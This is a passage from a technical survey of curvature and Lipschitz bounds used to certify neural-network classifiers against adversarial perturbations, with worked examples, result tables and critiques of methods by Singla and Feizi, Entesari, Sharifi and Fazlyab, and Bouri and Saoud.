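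If the minimising y lies on the boundary, the certificate is the exact distance, since y is a boundary point at that distance. This happens in the example at (0.5, 0.5). With η = 0.25, below the limit of 1/K = 0.325, the minimiser is the origin, and the certificate is the true distance of 0.707, compared with 0.681 from the closed formula. With the same K, the dual is never worse than the closed formula, because it uses the margin's actual values, and replacing them with the margin's quadratic lower bound gives the closed formula's radius.

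Singla and Feizi's algorithm takes more computing time than the closed formula, because it tries up to 30 values of η with up to 20 gradient steps for each, while the closed formula needs one gradient. Stopping the inner search early leaves a value above the minimum, which can make the certificate too large. An implementation can correct for this, since the error is at most the squared length of the remaining gradient divided by 2(1 − ηK).

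Singla and Feizi define their certificate as the distance from x to the minimiser. When the minimiser is not on the boundary, this certificate is valid but can be much smaller than √(2d(η)). At (5, 5), the boundary is 7.07 away and √(2d(η)) is 1.14, but the distance to the minimiser is about 8 × 10⁻⁹.

A similar dual problem finds the worst perturbation of a given length ρ. It is exact if its solution lies at distance ρ from x. Singla and Feizi use these solutions as training examples.

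### Results on handwritten digits

Singla and Feizi tested fully connected networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their layer counts include the output layer, so a two-layer network has one hidden layer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius above a chosen value. With ordinary training and sigmoid activations, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 54.17% for two layers and 0% for both three and four layers.

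The deeper networks were less fragile than this suggests. Under a PGD attack of the same size, the three networks still classified 76%, 85% and 83% of the images correctly. Certification fails because K is large. Setting y = x in the dual shows that d(η) is at most m/K, so the certified radius is at most √(2m/K). A radius of 0.5 therefore requires a margin of at least K/8.

Singla and Feizi report K for sigmoid networks that they trained on worst-case perturbations but without any penalty on curvature. These are averages over pairs of classes:

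| Layers | Largest curvature found at test images | Bound K | Margin needed for radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 | 72 | 9 |
| 3 | 19.2 | 3,295 | 412 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 343,582 | 42,948 |

The true curvature constant may exceed the values found at test images, but the ratio of almost 4,000 at four layers is probably due more to a loose bound than to missed curvature. The ratio was about 15,400 for a four-layer network with ordinary training.

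The looseness comes mostly from rₖ, a product of layer norms that enters the bound squared. The diagonal matrices W₁ = diag(10, 0.1) and W₂ = diag(0.1, 10) again illustrate this. With tanh after each matrix and the first unit's output as the score, the Jacobian B₂ has norm at most 1, but r₂ is 100. Squaring increases the overestimate from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10,000. The bound is 7,706, while the score's largest curvature is about 7.7.

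To keep K small during training, Singla and Feizi added γK to the loss, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. With γ = 0.01 and no adversarial training, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose to 83.53%, 88.33% and 89.61% for two, three and four layers, while ordinary accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. Adding adversarial training raised certified accuracy further, to 95.59%, 94.99% and 93.41%. For the four-layer network, this combination reduced K to 10.2, about six times the largest curvature found at test images. In separate tests with stronger penalties, solving the dual gave the exact distance to the boundary for 44.17%, 22.59% and 19.53% of test images, compared with 2.24%, 0.12% and 0.01% without a penalty.

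At the larger radius of 1.58, they compared softplus networks trained with both the penalty and the worst-case examples against COAP and CROWN-IBP, which they classify as interval-based. Those methods train a network to keep the bounds on its layers' outputs narrow. The table gives the better interval-based result for each depth.

| Layers | Curvature training: accuracy | Curvature training: certified | Interval-based: accuracy | Interval-based: certified |
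|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.68% | 69.79% | 89.49% | 44.96% |
| 3 | 97.43% | 57.78% | 87.77% | 44.74% |
| 4 | 95.60% | 53.19% | 90.17% | 44.66% |

The deeper networks needed stronger penalties. Raising γ from 0.01 to 0.07 increased the four-layer network's certified accuracy from 6.25% to 53.19%.

Singla and Feizi compute their curvature certificate only against the class with the second-highest score. Another class can have a nearer boundary if the margin against it falls faster, so certified accuracy against all nine other classes could be lower than reported. If the interval-based percentages cover all nine, the comparison is biased towards the curvature method.

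The certificate also works well only on networks trained for it. On an ordinary four-layer sigmoid network, its average radius was 0.0045, while CROWN, a method that encloses the network between linear functions, reached 0.195. After training with γ = 0.01, the curvature certificate averaged 1.053 and CROWN averaged 0.406. A tiny curvature certificate for an ordinary deep network is therefore weak evidence that the network isn't robust.

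### Composing curvature bounds

Singla and Feizi's formula assumes one output and layers that alternate between a weight matrix and an activation. Entesari and colleagues replace it with a rule for any composition of two smooth functions. If h(x) = f(g(x)), its Jacobian is Df(g(x)) Dg(x). Adding and subtracting one mixed term splits the change in this product between two inputs x and y:

Df(g(x)) (Dg(x) − Dg(y)) + (Df(g(x)) − Df(g(y))) Dg(y)

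In the first part, Df has norm at most Lip(f), the Lipschitz constant of f, and Dg changes by at most curv(g)‖x − y‖, where curv denotes the curvature constant. In the second part, the input of f moves by at most Lip(g)‖x − y‖, so Df changes by at most curv(f) times that, and Dg contributes another factor of Lip(g). Together,

curv(f∘g) ≤ Lip(f) × curv(g) + curv(f) × Lip(g)²

Applying the rule one layer at a time gives a bound for the whole network. For each layer, the method needs only the layer's Lipschitz constant, its curvature constant, and a Lipschitz constant for all the preceding layers combined. Entesari and colleagues compute this last constant with LipLT. The method therefore covers convolutions, activations such as ELU, and residual layers, which add their input back to their output.

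For a layer σ(Wx), the simplest curvature constant is s₂ times ‖W‖ times the length of the longest row of W. A tighter constant is s₂ times the spectral norm of the matrix formed by multiplying each row of W by its own length. If W has one row of length 3 along the first input and sixteen rows of length 1 along the second, the simple constant is 12s₂ and the tighter one is 9s₂. In the example network, both are 1.54 for the hidden layer. The final linear layer has no curvature and multiplies this by 2, so the rule again produces the exact value of 3.079.

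If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the bound for the whole network is the sum of the layers' curvature constants, so it grows linearly with depth instead of exponentially.

On a six-layer MNIST network trained with a curvature penalty, the new bound gave larger certified radii than Singla and Feizi's. Entesari and colleagues used the dual certificate for both, so the difference came from K. The new bound isn't always better. On the small diagonal network above, the layer-by-layer rule gives 8,468, slightly worse than Singla and Feizi's 7,706.

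### Anchoring the bound at one input

The composition rule also has a version for anchored constants:

curv(f∘g at x) ≤ Lip(f) × curv(g at x) + ‖Dg(x)‖ × curv(f at g(x)) × Lip(g at x)

One factor of Lip(g) becomes the Jacobian norm at x, which is often much smaller than Lip(g), and the other becomes an anchored constant. Lip(f) stays global because f can be evaluated at any point once the input is perturbed.

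For tanh, the anchored Lipschitz constant at z is the slope of the steepest line from the point (z, tanh z) to another point on the curve. That line is tangent to the curve at the other point, which can be found by bisection. Entesari and colleagues compute these slopes in advance for a grid of values and look them up. An implementation has to round the slopes up to cover values between grid points, so that the result remains a proven bound.

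Anchoring lowers K only slightly for the example network, from 3.079 to 2.93 at (0.5, 0.5). On trained MNIST networks of several depths, it significantly reduced both the Lipschitz and the curvature bounds.

Entesari and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on the global curvature bound. At radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, they compared these with networks trained by Fazlyab and colleagues' margin-maximising method and with SLL, a design whose residual layers all have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

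| Network and training | Accuracy | Certified at 0.141 | Certified at 0.282 | Certified at 0.424 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, margin-maximising | 58.57% | 36.25% | 18.36% | 7.37% |
| Convolutional, curvature penalty | 61.15% | 49.53% | 33.36% | 16.95% |
| Fully connected, margin-maximising | 60.63% | 42.73% | 24.75% | 12.6% |
| Fully connected, curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.09% | 40.8% | 29.17% |
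| SLL | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| SLL with curvature penalty | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

With ordinary training, the convolutional and fully connected networks had accuracies of 79.95% and 61.89%, and neither had any certified images at these radii. The penalty therefore lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by about 19 percentage points but did not lower the fully connected network's. With the penalty, the fully connected network also had higher certified accuracy at every radius, although convolutional networks usually do better on images. Lowering the convolutional network's bound probably requires losing much of its accuracy advantage.

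### Matrix-valued and local bounds

A single number K allows the margin to curve equally in every direction. Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks*, keep the directions for networks with one hidden layer. They construct two matrices N and M such that, for every direction v and every x in a region,

vᵀNv ≤ vᵀ ∇²(score) v ≤ vᵀMv

With one hidden layer, the Hessian is a sum of fixed matrices, one per unit, each multiplied by an output weight and the second derivative of the unit's activation. Only the second derivatives depend on x. The upper bound M uses each unit's largest second derivative if its output weight is positive and its smallest if the weight is negative. The lower bound N reverses these choices. Singla and Feizi had used the same construction with limits on the second derivatives that hold for all inputs, while Sharifi and Fazlyab compute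 separate limits for each unit over the region.

In the ball of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0.5), the example's first hidden unit receives values between 0.859 and 1.141, where the second derivative of tanh lies between −0.718 and −0.548. N is therefore −1.436 times the matrix of ones, and M is −1.095 times it. The spectral norm is at most 2.87 in this ball, compared with 3.079 globally. Because both matrices are negative multiples of the matrix of ones, the margin has no curvature along (1, −1) and curves downwards along (1, 1) throughout the ball. A robustness certificate needs only N, since upward curvature can't bring the margin closer to zero.

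With more hidden layers, matrix bounds become hard to derive, so Sharifi and Fazlyab return to bounding the spectral norm. They keep Singla and Feizi's sum but replace the product rₖ with a better Lipschitz bound for the part of the network that ends at the inputs of layer k. The diagonal network shows how much depends on this choice:

| Method | Bound (true value about 7.7) |
|---|---|
| Entesari and colleagues, layer by layer | 8,468 |
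| Singla and Feizi | 7,706 |
| Sharifi and Fazlyab with LipLT | 1,971 |
| Sharifi and Fazlyab with LipSDP-Neuron | 8.5 |

In this network, nearly all of the looseness comes from the Lipschitz bounds, and very little from the way the Hessian formula combines them.

The local version of LipLT finds the range of slopes for each unit over the region, then uses that range to choose the slope of the activation's linear part. Setting this slope to half the unit's steepest slope never gives a worse bound than the product of norms. The midpoint of the range, a more natural choice, can give a worse bound than the product when the ranges differ between units. In one example, the product bound is 6.22, the midpoint gives 6.56, half the steepest slope gives 6.09, and optimising the split between the linear part and the rest of the activation gives 5.96.

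Sharifi and Fazlyab use the bounds for reachability analysis, which encloses every output that a network can produce from a set of inputs. Their algorithm keeps splitting the input set into smaller boxes until the bounds reach a chosen accuracy, so a tighter Hessian bound means fewer boxes. They tested it on a controller for a simulated quadrotor, a network with six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units:

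| Lipschitz bounds inside the Hessian bound | Boxes | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 1.67 million | 711 s |
| Local LipLT | 0.93 million | 375 s |
| LipSDP | 0.46 million | 181 s |

LipSDP's extra computation was worthwhile here. On a smaller control problem, it saved few boxes compared with LipLT, and the whole run took 1.36 seconds instead of 0.53. On the quadrotor, an earlier method that used only Lipschitz constants needed 4.89 million boxes and 679 seconds. That method also used LipSDP's constants, so the improvement over it came from the gradient and curvature terms.

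The method slows down as depth increases. It took 0.05, 1.9 and 47.5 seconds on small random tanh networks with one, two and three hidden layers. A competing method based on polynomial approximations took at most 0.17 seconds, but its enclosures were looser on the deeper networks.

A local bound also requires care with the radius, because it holds only inside the ball where it was computed. Singla and Feizi describe a local refinement for networks with one hidden layer. They compute the global certificate, take it as the radius of a ball, recompute the curvature inside the ball, and use the resulting larger certificate as the next radius. They report that this raises certified accuracy from 54.17% to 58.06% for the ordinary two-layer network. As described, the procedure doesn't prove the larger radius, which extends outside the ball. At (5, 5) in the example, the curvature is almost zero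 within a ball of radius 1.14, and putting this local value into the closed formula gives a radius of about 1,550, although the boundary is only 7.07 away. Mustafa and colleagues avoid the error by capping the result at the ball's radius. To improve on the global certificate, one then has to start from a larger ball.

### The problem with ReLU

Away from its kinks, a ReLU network has a Hessian of zero, which proves nothing about robustness. Consider a network with one input whose margin is

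m(x) = 1 − 10 × ReLU(x − 0.1)

At x = 0, the margin is 1 and its slope is 0. The second derivative is 0 everywhere except at x = 0.1, where the slope jumps from 0 to −10. The margin reaches zero at x = 0.2, although using K = 0 would imply that no perturbation can change the prediction. Because of the jump, the slope has no finite Lipschitz constant, so no valid K exists.

Replacing the ReLU with a smooth approximation helps only if the approximation is not too close. The function log(1 + e^(bz))/b approaches the ReLU as b grows, but its largest second derivative, b/4, grows without limit.

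For networks with one hidden layer, Singla and Feizi avoid the Hessian by finding a quadratic function that lies below the margin throughout a ball of radius ρ around x. For each hidden unit, they first compute the lowest and highest inputs, l and u, that it can receive in the ball. If both have the same sign, the ReLU is linear over the whole range. Otherwise, two parabolas enclose it. The lower one is

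z(z − l)/(u − l)

which meets the ReLU at l, 0 and u. When l is at least as large as u in absolute value, the upper one is

u(z − l)²/(u − l)²

A slightly different formula applies when u is larger. Units with a positive output weight use the lower parabola, and units with a negative weight use the upper one. The sum is a quadratic function of x that never exceeds the margin inside the ball. Finding the nearest point where this function is zero is a nonconvex problem, but it can be solved exactly and efficiently because it has only one quadratic constraint.

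For the one-input network and ρ = 0.2, the hidden unit receives values between −0.3 and 0.1. The upper parabola gives

m(x) ≥ 1 − (x + 0.2)²/0.16

This lower bound reaches zero at x = 0.2, so the method certifies the exact distance.

The certificate holds only up to ρ, so the method searches for the largest ρ at which the whole ball is safe. The printed search rule raises ρ when the computed distance is too small, but it should lower ρ. The printed rule for replacing the lower parabola with zero also appears reversed, although this loosens the bound without invalidating it. On a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units, the average radius against the second-ranked class was 0.592, compared with 0.501 for CROWN. Extending the method to another hidden layer is difficult because a parabola applied to a parabola is no longer quadratic.

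Randomised smoothing also obtains finite curvature from a ReLU network, by averaging the classifier's decisions over Gaussian noise added to the input. Singla and Feizi prove that, for any classifier and noise with standard deviation s, every eigenvalue of the averaged function's Hessian lies between −1/s² and 1/s². The certificate then applies to the smoothed classifier. It holds only with high probability because the average is estimated from a large but finite number of samples.

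### Measuring the Hessian norm at one input

Power iteration also works for the Hessian H of a single output at a given x, and it needs only products of H with a vector. To compute Hv, one takes the gradient of the margin, forms its dot product with the fixed vector v, and differentiates the result with respect to x. Automatic differentiation does this without building H, using a small multiple of the compute needed for one gradient.

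The Hessian is symmetric, so each round needs only the product Hv, while the Jacobian also requires a product with its transpose. The length of Hv is the current estimate, and Hv scaled to length 1 is the next v. In the example at (0.5, 0.5), starting from v = (1, 0) gives a first estimate of 1.809 and a second of 2.559, which is the exact norm. As with the Jacobian, a run stopped before it converges can only underestimate the norm.

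The sign of v·Hv after convergence shows whether the strongest curvature is upwards or downwards. Here v·Hv is −2.559, so the margin curves downwards. If the largest positive and negative eigenvalues have equal size, v may never converge to one direction, but the length of Hv still converges to the norm.

For robustness, the most negative eigenvalue matters more than the largest absolute one. A second run can find the most negative eigenvalue by replacing Hv with Hv − cv, where c is the norm from the first run. This subtracts c from every eigenvalue, so the most negative one becomes the largest in absolute value. Adding c back to the converged value of v·(Hv − cv) recovers the original eigenvalue.

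With several outputs, the tensor spectral norm also requires a search over output directions. One method is to fix a unit vector u of output weights, run power iteration on the Hessian of the weighted sum to find a unit input direction v, and then replace u with the vector whose entries are vᵀHᵢv for each output i, scaled to length 1. Repeating these steps never lowers the estimate if each power iteration converges and starts from the previous v, but the search can stop at a local maximum, so trying several starting points helps. For the example's two scores at (0.5, 0.5), the tensor norm is 1.809. The margin's Hessian norm is √2 times as large because the two scores curve by equal amounts in opposite directions.

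On a ReLU network, the procedure returns zero at almost every input. On a smooth network, the largest value it returns over many inputs is a lower bound on K, so a claimed curvature bound below that value is wrong. Jacobian measurements can reveal a faulty Lipschitz bound in the same way.

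## Converting between entrywise and spectral bounds

Interval methods such as RecurJac bound each entry of the Jacobian separately, while the Euclidean certified radii require bounds on spectral norms. Entrywise bounds can always be converted to spectral ones, but the conversion can multiply the bound by anything from 1 to several thousand, depending on the derivatives and the method.

Loosening the bound by a given factor shrinks the first-order certified radius more than the second-order one. The first-order radius is m/L, so doubling L halves it. When the gradient at x is close to zero, the second-order radius is about √(2m/K), so doubling K reduces it by about 29%.

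### From the largest entry to the spectral norm

For any matrix or tensor with N entries,

max-entry norm ≤ spectral norm ≤ Frobenius norm ≤ √N × max-entry norm

The spectral norm is at least as large as the absolute value of any entry, because it is defined as a maximum over unit vectors. Choosing vectors that each have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere gives one entry of the array. If that entry is negative, flipping the sign of one vector makes the result positive.

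The second inequality follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Multiplying a three-way tensor T by unit vectors u, v and w gives the sum of Tᵢⱼₖuᵢvⱼwₖ, which is at most the Frobenius norm of T times the square root of the sum of uᵢ²vⱼ²wₖ². This last sum equals 1 because it is the product of the squared lengths of u, v and w. The third inequality holds because the squared Frobenius norm is a sum of N squares, each at most the square of the largest entry in absolute value.

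The conversion factor from the largest entry to the spectral norm is √N, where N is the number of entries. A classifier for small colour images, with 10 outputs and 3,072 inputs, has a Jacobian with 30,720 entries, so the factor is about 175. Its Hessian tensor has about 94 million entries, so the factor is about 9,715.

The conversion is exact if all the entries have the same absolute value and the array is an outer product of vectors (has rank one). The example network's Hessian tensor at (0.5, 0.5) meets both conditions. Its eight entries all have absolute value 0.640, and it equals −0.640 times the outer product of (1, −1), (1, 1) and (1, 1). The conversion gives 0.640 × √8 = 1.809, which is the exact norm. For the example's Jacobian, the largest entry is 1.42, so the conversion gives 2.84, but the true norm is 2. The conversion is much looser for the d by d identity matrix. The matrix's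 largest entry and spectral norm are both 1, but it has d² entries, so the conversion gives d.

In the opposite direction, a spectral bound is already a valid limit on every entry. Going from the spectral norm back to the Frobenius norm requires a factor, which Wang, Dao Duc and colleagues (2016), in *Operator Norm Inequalities Between Tensor Unfoldings on the Partition Lattice*, put at

Frobenius norm ≤ √(product of the dimensions / largest dimension) × spectral norm

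*Extreme ratio between spectral and Frobenius norms of nonnegative tensors* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2022) credits this bound to Qi (2011). For a matrix, the factor is the square root of the smaller dimension, because the number of nonzero singular values can't exceed that dimension. For the 10 by 3,072 by 3,072 Hessian tensor, the factor is √(10 × 3,072), again about 175.

A function with two inputs and two outputs attains the bound:

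f(x) = ((x₁² − x₂²)/2, x₁x₂)

Its two Hessians have rows (1, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 1), (1, 0). Their sum, weighted by the entries of a unit vector (u₁, u₂), has rows (u₁, u₂) and (u₂, −u₁), and its eigenvalues are always 1 and −1. The tensor spectral norm is therefore 1. The Frobenius norm is 2, which equals √(8/2).

So the Frobenius norm of that Hessian tensor is at most 175 times its spectral norm, while the largest entry times √N can be 9,715 times the spectral norm. The larger factor occurs when the tensor has a single nonzero entry, in which case the Frobenius norm equals the spectral norm. Reducing a whole array of entry limits to the largest one can therefore make the bound much looser.

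### The spectral norm of the entry limits

A better conversion puts the entry limits in a matrix B, so that |Jᵢⱼ(x)| ≤ Bᵢⱼ for every x in the region, and takes the spectral norm of B. For any unit vectors u and v,

|uᵀJ(x)v| ≤ Σ |uᵢ| |Jᵢⱼ(x)| |vⱼ| ≤ Σ |uᵢ| Bᵢⱼ |vⱼ| ≤ ‖B‖

The last step holds because replacing the entries of u and v by their absolute values leaves both lengths at 1. The same argument works for tensors. The resulting bound is never larger than the Frobenius norm of the limits, because the chain of inequalities also applies to B.

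For the example's Jacobian at (0.5, 0.5), B has rows (1.42, 0.58) and (0.58, 1.42), and its spectral norm is exactly 2. The entry limits computed earlier for the ball of radius 0.1 around that input have a spectral norm of 2.18 and a Frobenius norm of 2.34. The largest limit times √N is 3.03.

Entrywise bounds discard the signs of the entries, which can make the converted spectral bound much too large. An n by n Hadamard matrix has entries of 1 and −1 and orthogonal rows of length √n, so its spectral norm is √n. Its entrywise bounds form a matrix of ones, whose spectral norm is n, so the converted bound is √n times too large. The example's W is the 2 by 2 case, with a true norm of about 1.41 and a converted bound of 2.

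Replacing a matrix's entries with their absolute values gives a matrix whose spectral norm is at most the original's Frobenius norm, which is at most √(smaller dimension) times the original's spectral norm. Ignoring signs therefore loosens a spectral bound by at most a factor of √(smaller dimension), which is at most 3.2 for a Jacobian with 10 rows. The gradient of a single margin has only one row, so its bound doesn't loosen, but the bound for the Hessian of a margin with 3,072 inputs can loosen by a factor of 55.

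These caps assume that all entries reach their limits at the same input. If they reach them at different inputs, the loss can be larger. Suppose a Jacobian has one entry equal to 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the 1 appears in every position as x varies. Its norm is always 1, but the matrix of limits is all ones and has norm √N.

If the intervals are narrow, one can keep the signs by splitting each interval into its midpoint and half its width. Collecting these in matrices M and R gives

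‖J(x)‖ ≤ ‖M‖ + ‖R‖

by the triangle inequality and the argument above, applied to J(x) − M. If every entry of W could vary by 0.1 in either direction, this would give 1.41 + 0.2 = 1.61, while the array of limits would give 2.2. In the example's ball both methods give 2.18.

A cheaper bound needs no singular values:

‖J(x)‖ ≤ √(largest row sum of B × largest column sum of B)

The proof splits each Bᵢⱼ into √Bᵢⱼ × √Bᵢⱼ and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the sum of |uᵢ|Bᵢⱼ|vⱼ|. The table compares the methods when each entry's limit equals its absolute value.

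| Matrix | True norm | Norm of the limits | Row and column sums | Frobenius norm | √N × largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example Jacobian at (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.17 | 2.84 |
| W | 1.41 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 by 100 identity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 by 100, ones in the first row and column only | 10.46 | 10.46 | 100 | 14.11 | 100 |

The norm of the matrix of limits, ‖B‖, is at least as tight as any bound to its right. Power iteration underestimates ‖B‖ if it stops before converging. But because B is nonnegative, for any vector v with positive entries, ‖B‖² is at most the largest ratio of an entry of BᵀBv to the matching entry of v. Using the final vector of power iteration as v gives a proven bound, apart from rounding error.

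Some methods, such as Shi and colleagues' linear bound propagation, bound the sum of absolute entries in each row directly. A row's Euclidean length is at most this sum, so the spectral norm of a Jacobian with 10 rows is at most √10 times the largest row sum. For a single margin, the Jacobian has one row, so its spectral norm is at most the row sum itself.

### Unfoldings

No standard routine computes the exact spectral norm of a three-way Hessian tensor. An unfolding merges two of the tensor's modes to rearrange its entries into a matrix, whose spectral norm is its largest singular value. Wang and colleagues prove that the spectral norm of the unfolded array is an upper bound on that of the original. Merging the first two modes replaces the products uᵢvⱼ of two unit vectors' entries with an arbitrary unit vector that has one entry for each pair (i, j). The products themselves form such a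 unit vector, so the maximum that defines the spectral norm is taken over a larger set after merging and cannot be smaller.

Unfolding a tensor by merging two modes of sizes p and q increases its spectral norm by at most a factor of √min(p, q). The proof fixes the vectors for all the other modes at the values that attain the unfolded tensor's spectral norm. Contracting the original tensor with these vectors leaves a p × q matrix whose Frobenius norm equals the unfolded tensor's spectral norm. The matrix's spectral norm is at least its Frobenius norm divided by √min(p, q), and the original tensor's spectral norm is at least as large as the matrix's.

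For 10 outputs and 3,072 inputs, the possible unfoldings are very different in quality:

| Modes merged | Resulting array | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with one input mode | 30,720 by 3,072 matrix | 3.2 |
| The two input modes | 10 by 9,437,184 matrix | 55 |
| All three modes | Vector, whose norm is the Frobenius norm | 175 |

The first unfolding stacks the Hessians of the ten scores on top of each other. Because each Hessian is symmetric, the stack's norm is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of H₁² + ⋯ + H₁₀². Each round of power iteration computes Hᵢ(Hᵢv) for every score, which takes two Hessian-vector products per score. For the example network, the stack's norm is 1.809, which equals the tensor's spectral norm because the tensor has rank one. For the function with outputs (x₁² − x₂²)/2 and x₁x₂, the sum of the squared Hessians is twice the identity, so the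 stack's norm is √2. The tensor's spectral norm is 1, and this ratio of √2 is the largest possible for two outputs.

When only a separate upper bound on each score's Hessian norm is available, the square root of the sum of the squared bounds is still an upper bound on the tensor norm. In the example, both scores have Hessian norm 1.279, so this bound is √2 × 1.279, which is again 1.809.

Entry limits for the whole tensor form a nonnegative tensor, which we can unfold in the same way. We can also bound its spectral norm by its Frobenius norm, which overestimates less in the worst case than it does for tensors with mixed signs. Cao and colleagues show that for nonnegative tensors with N entries and equal dimensions, the largest ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm is of order N^(1/4). A nonnegative tensor's spectral norm is at least its largest entry, a, and also at least the sum of its entries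 divided by √N. If F is the Frobenius norm, the entries add up to at least F²/a. The product of the two lower bounds is therefore at least F²/√N, so the spectral norm is at least F/N^(1/4). For the 10 by 3,072 by 3,072 tensor, nonnegativity reduces the largest possible ratio from 175 to 99.

### How hard the tensor norm is to compute

The upper bounds above are useful because the exact norm is hard to compute. *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard* (Hillar and Lim, 2013) proves that computing the spectral norm of a three-way tensor is NP-hard, and so is approximating it to high accuracy. This holds even for symmetric tensors, whose entries don't change when their indices are reordered. Every symmetric n by n by n tensor is the Hessian tensor of a function whose outputs are the partial derivatives of a cubic polynomial, so the result also applies to Hessian tensors.

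Majumdar (2026), in *Tensor Spectral Threshold is ∃ℝ-Hard*, gives a stronger kind of hardness. The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, and it lies between NP and PSPACE. Majumdar starts from a system of equations zᵀQᵢz = 0 on the unit sphere and forms the polynomial

p(z) = b‖z‖⁴ − Σᵢ (zᵀQᵢz)²

where b is a suitable constant. Its maximum on the sphere is b exactly when the system has a solution, since any unsolved equation subtracts something. Deciding whether a tensor norm reaches b is therefore as hard as solving the system. The polynomial has degree four, so the proof covers symmetric tensors with four modes, such as the fourth derivatives of a single score. It does not cover a Hessian tensor, which has three.

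Both results concern tensors whose dimensions may all grow. A classifier usually has many inputs but few outputs, which makes the norm easier to compute. *Complexity and computation for the spectral norm and nuclear norm* (Hu, Jiang and Li, 2023) shows that if one dimension is fixed, an algorithm can compute the norm to any chosen accuracy in time polynomial in the other two. The algorithm repeatedly guesses a value for the norm and checks whether the guess is too high by testing whether a system of quadratic equations has a solution.

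The algorithm is only of theoretical interest. With p variables and q equations, the test takes on the order of p^(cq²) operations, where c is a constant. For 10 outputs and 3,072 inputs, p is 6,155 and q is 12, so even c = 1 would mean more than 10⁵⁰⁰ operations.

Hu and colleagues therefore also give a practical approximation, based on a grid of points on a sphere, and ran it on tensors with a smallest dimension of up to 6 and other dimensions of 50 or more. For a network with two outputs, each unit vector of output weights gives an ordinary matrix, the weighted sum of the two Hessians. Opposite vectors give the same norm, so it is enough to try 180 directions one degree apart. The direction with the largest norm is then at most half a degree from one of those tried. For fixed input vectors, the tensor's value is linear in the output weights, so the largest matrix norm found is at least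 cos(0.5°) times the tensor's true norm. Dividing by this cosine gives an upper bound that is at most 0.004% too high. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of outputs, so a network with ten outputs would need far more of them.

Certifying predictions doesn't require these conversions. The Hessian of a single margin is a symmetric matrix, so its spectral norm is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. A classifier with 10 classes needs nine of these norms at each input, one for each class other than the predicted one.

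### The Growth Bound Matrix

Entry limits have a natural use in text classification, where an attacker replaces words with synonyms. A network represents each word as a vector, often with 300 entries, and a substitution replaces one vector with another. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) call a matrix M a Growth Bound Matrix (GBM) if |∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ| ≤ Mᵢⱼ for every input in the region. Integrating the derivative along the step from x to x + δ then gives

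|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|

This bound works well for synonym substitutions and doesn't have to be converted to a spectral norm. The sum has a separate part for each word, so the worst case is the total from the worst substitution for each word. With up to eight synonyms per word, checking every version of an N-word text would take up to 9ᴺ evaluations, but computing the bound takes only 8N sums. A Euclidean bound would have to allow for the combined length of all the changes, which is 11.3 if every word in a 512-word review moves by 0.5.

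Bouri and Saoud derive M for three architectures:

- **LSTM**, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and uses gates to control what it remembers. The derivation encloses each gate's input in an interval and passes the intervals through the chain rule.
- **S4**, a state space model, whose basic cell is linear. Its derivatives are constant, so M is exact and consists of absolute values of products of the weight matrices.
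- **A convolutional network** with ReLU activations, which applies filters to short runs of words and keeps each filter's largest response. Since no ReLU slope exceeds 1, an entry of M is the largest weight with which the filter can meet that input.

Training adds β times the sum of the entries of M to the loss. For a nonnegative matrix, this sum is an upper bound on the spectral norm, though it can be √N times too large. The penalty reduced the sum from 96.5 to 45.3 for a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), which reads the text in both directions, and from 10,475 to 4,010 for a convolutional network. An epoch of BiLSTM training took 25 seconds with the penalty and 4 minutes 53 seconds with a defence that propagates intervals through the whole network.

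The tests used IMDB film reviews, which have two classes, and Yahoo! Answers questions, which have ten. On IMDB, PSO, an attack that searches over combinations of word replacements, reduced an ordinary convolutional network's accuracy from 89.7% to 1.4%. With the GBM penalty, the network's accuracy was 90.2% without an attack and 84.3% under PSO. S4 improved less, reaching 42.6% under PSO.

With word vectors from the language model BERT, accuracy under an attack called TextFooler was 90.6%, compared with 10.3% for plain BERT. The theory doesn't seem to fully support this result, because M limits only the layers after BERT. Replacing one word can change BERT's vectors for all the other words, and the GBM doesn't bound that change.

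### The Smooth Growth Bound Tensor

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, extend the approach to second derivatives. A Smooth Growth Bound Tensor T satisfies |∂²Fᵢ/∂xⱼ∂xₖ| ≤ Tᵢⱼₖ for every input in the region. Their main proposition is

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

The inequality is correct, but it can't improve on the GBM because the first sum is a valid bound on its own and the second can only add to it. Improving on the GBM requires using the gradient at x instead of M. The proof starts with that gradient but then replaces it with its bound, M.

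The example's margin shows the difference. Over all inputs, the two entries of its gradient are at most 2 and the four entries of its Hessian are at most 1.540. At (0.5, 0.5), each gradient entry is 0.840. If no coordinate moves by more than r, the three bounds on the loss of margin, and the radii they certify, are:

| Bound | Loss of margin | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| GBM alone | 4r | 0.381 |
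| GBM plus second-order term | 4r + 3.08r² | 0.308 |
| Gradient at x plus second-order term | 1.68r + 3.08r² | 0.482 |

The true largest-coordinate distance is 0.5. Adding curvature to the GBM makes the certified radius smaller, while adding it to the measured gradient brings the radius within 4% of the true distance.

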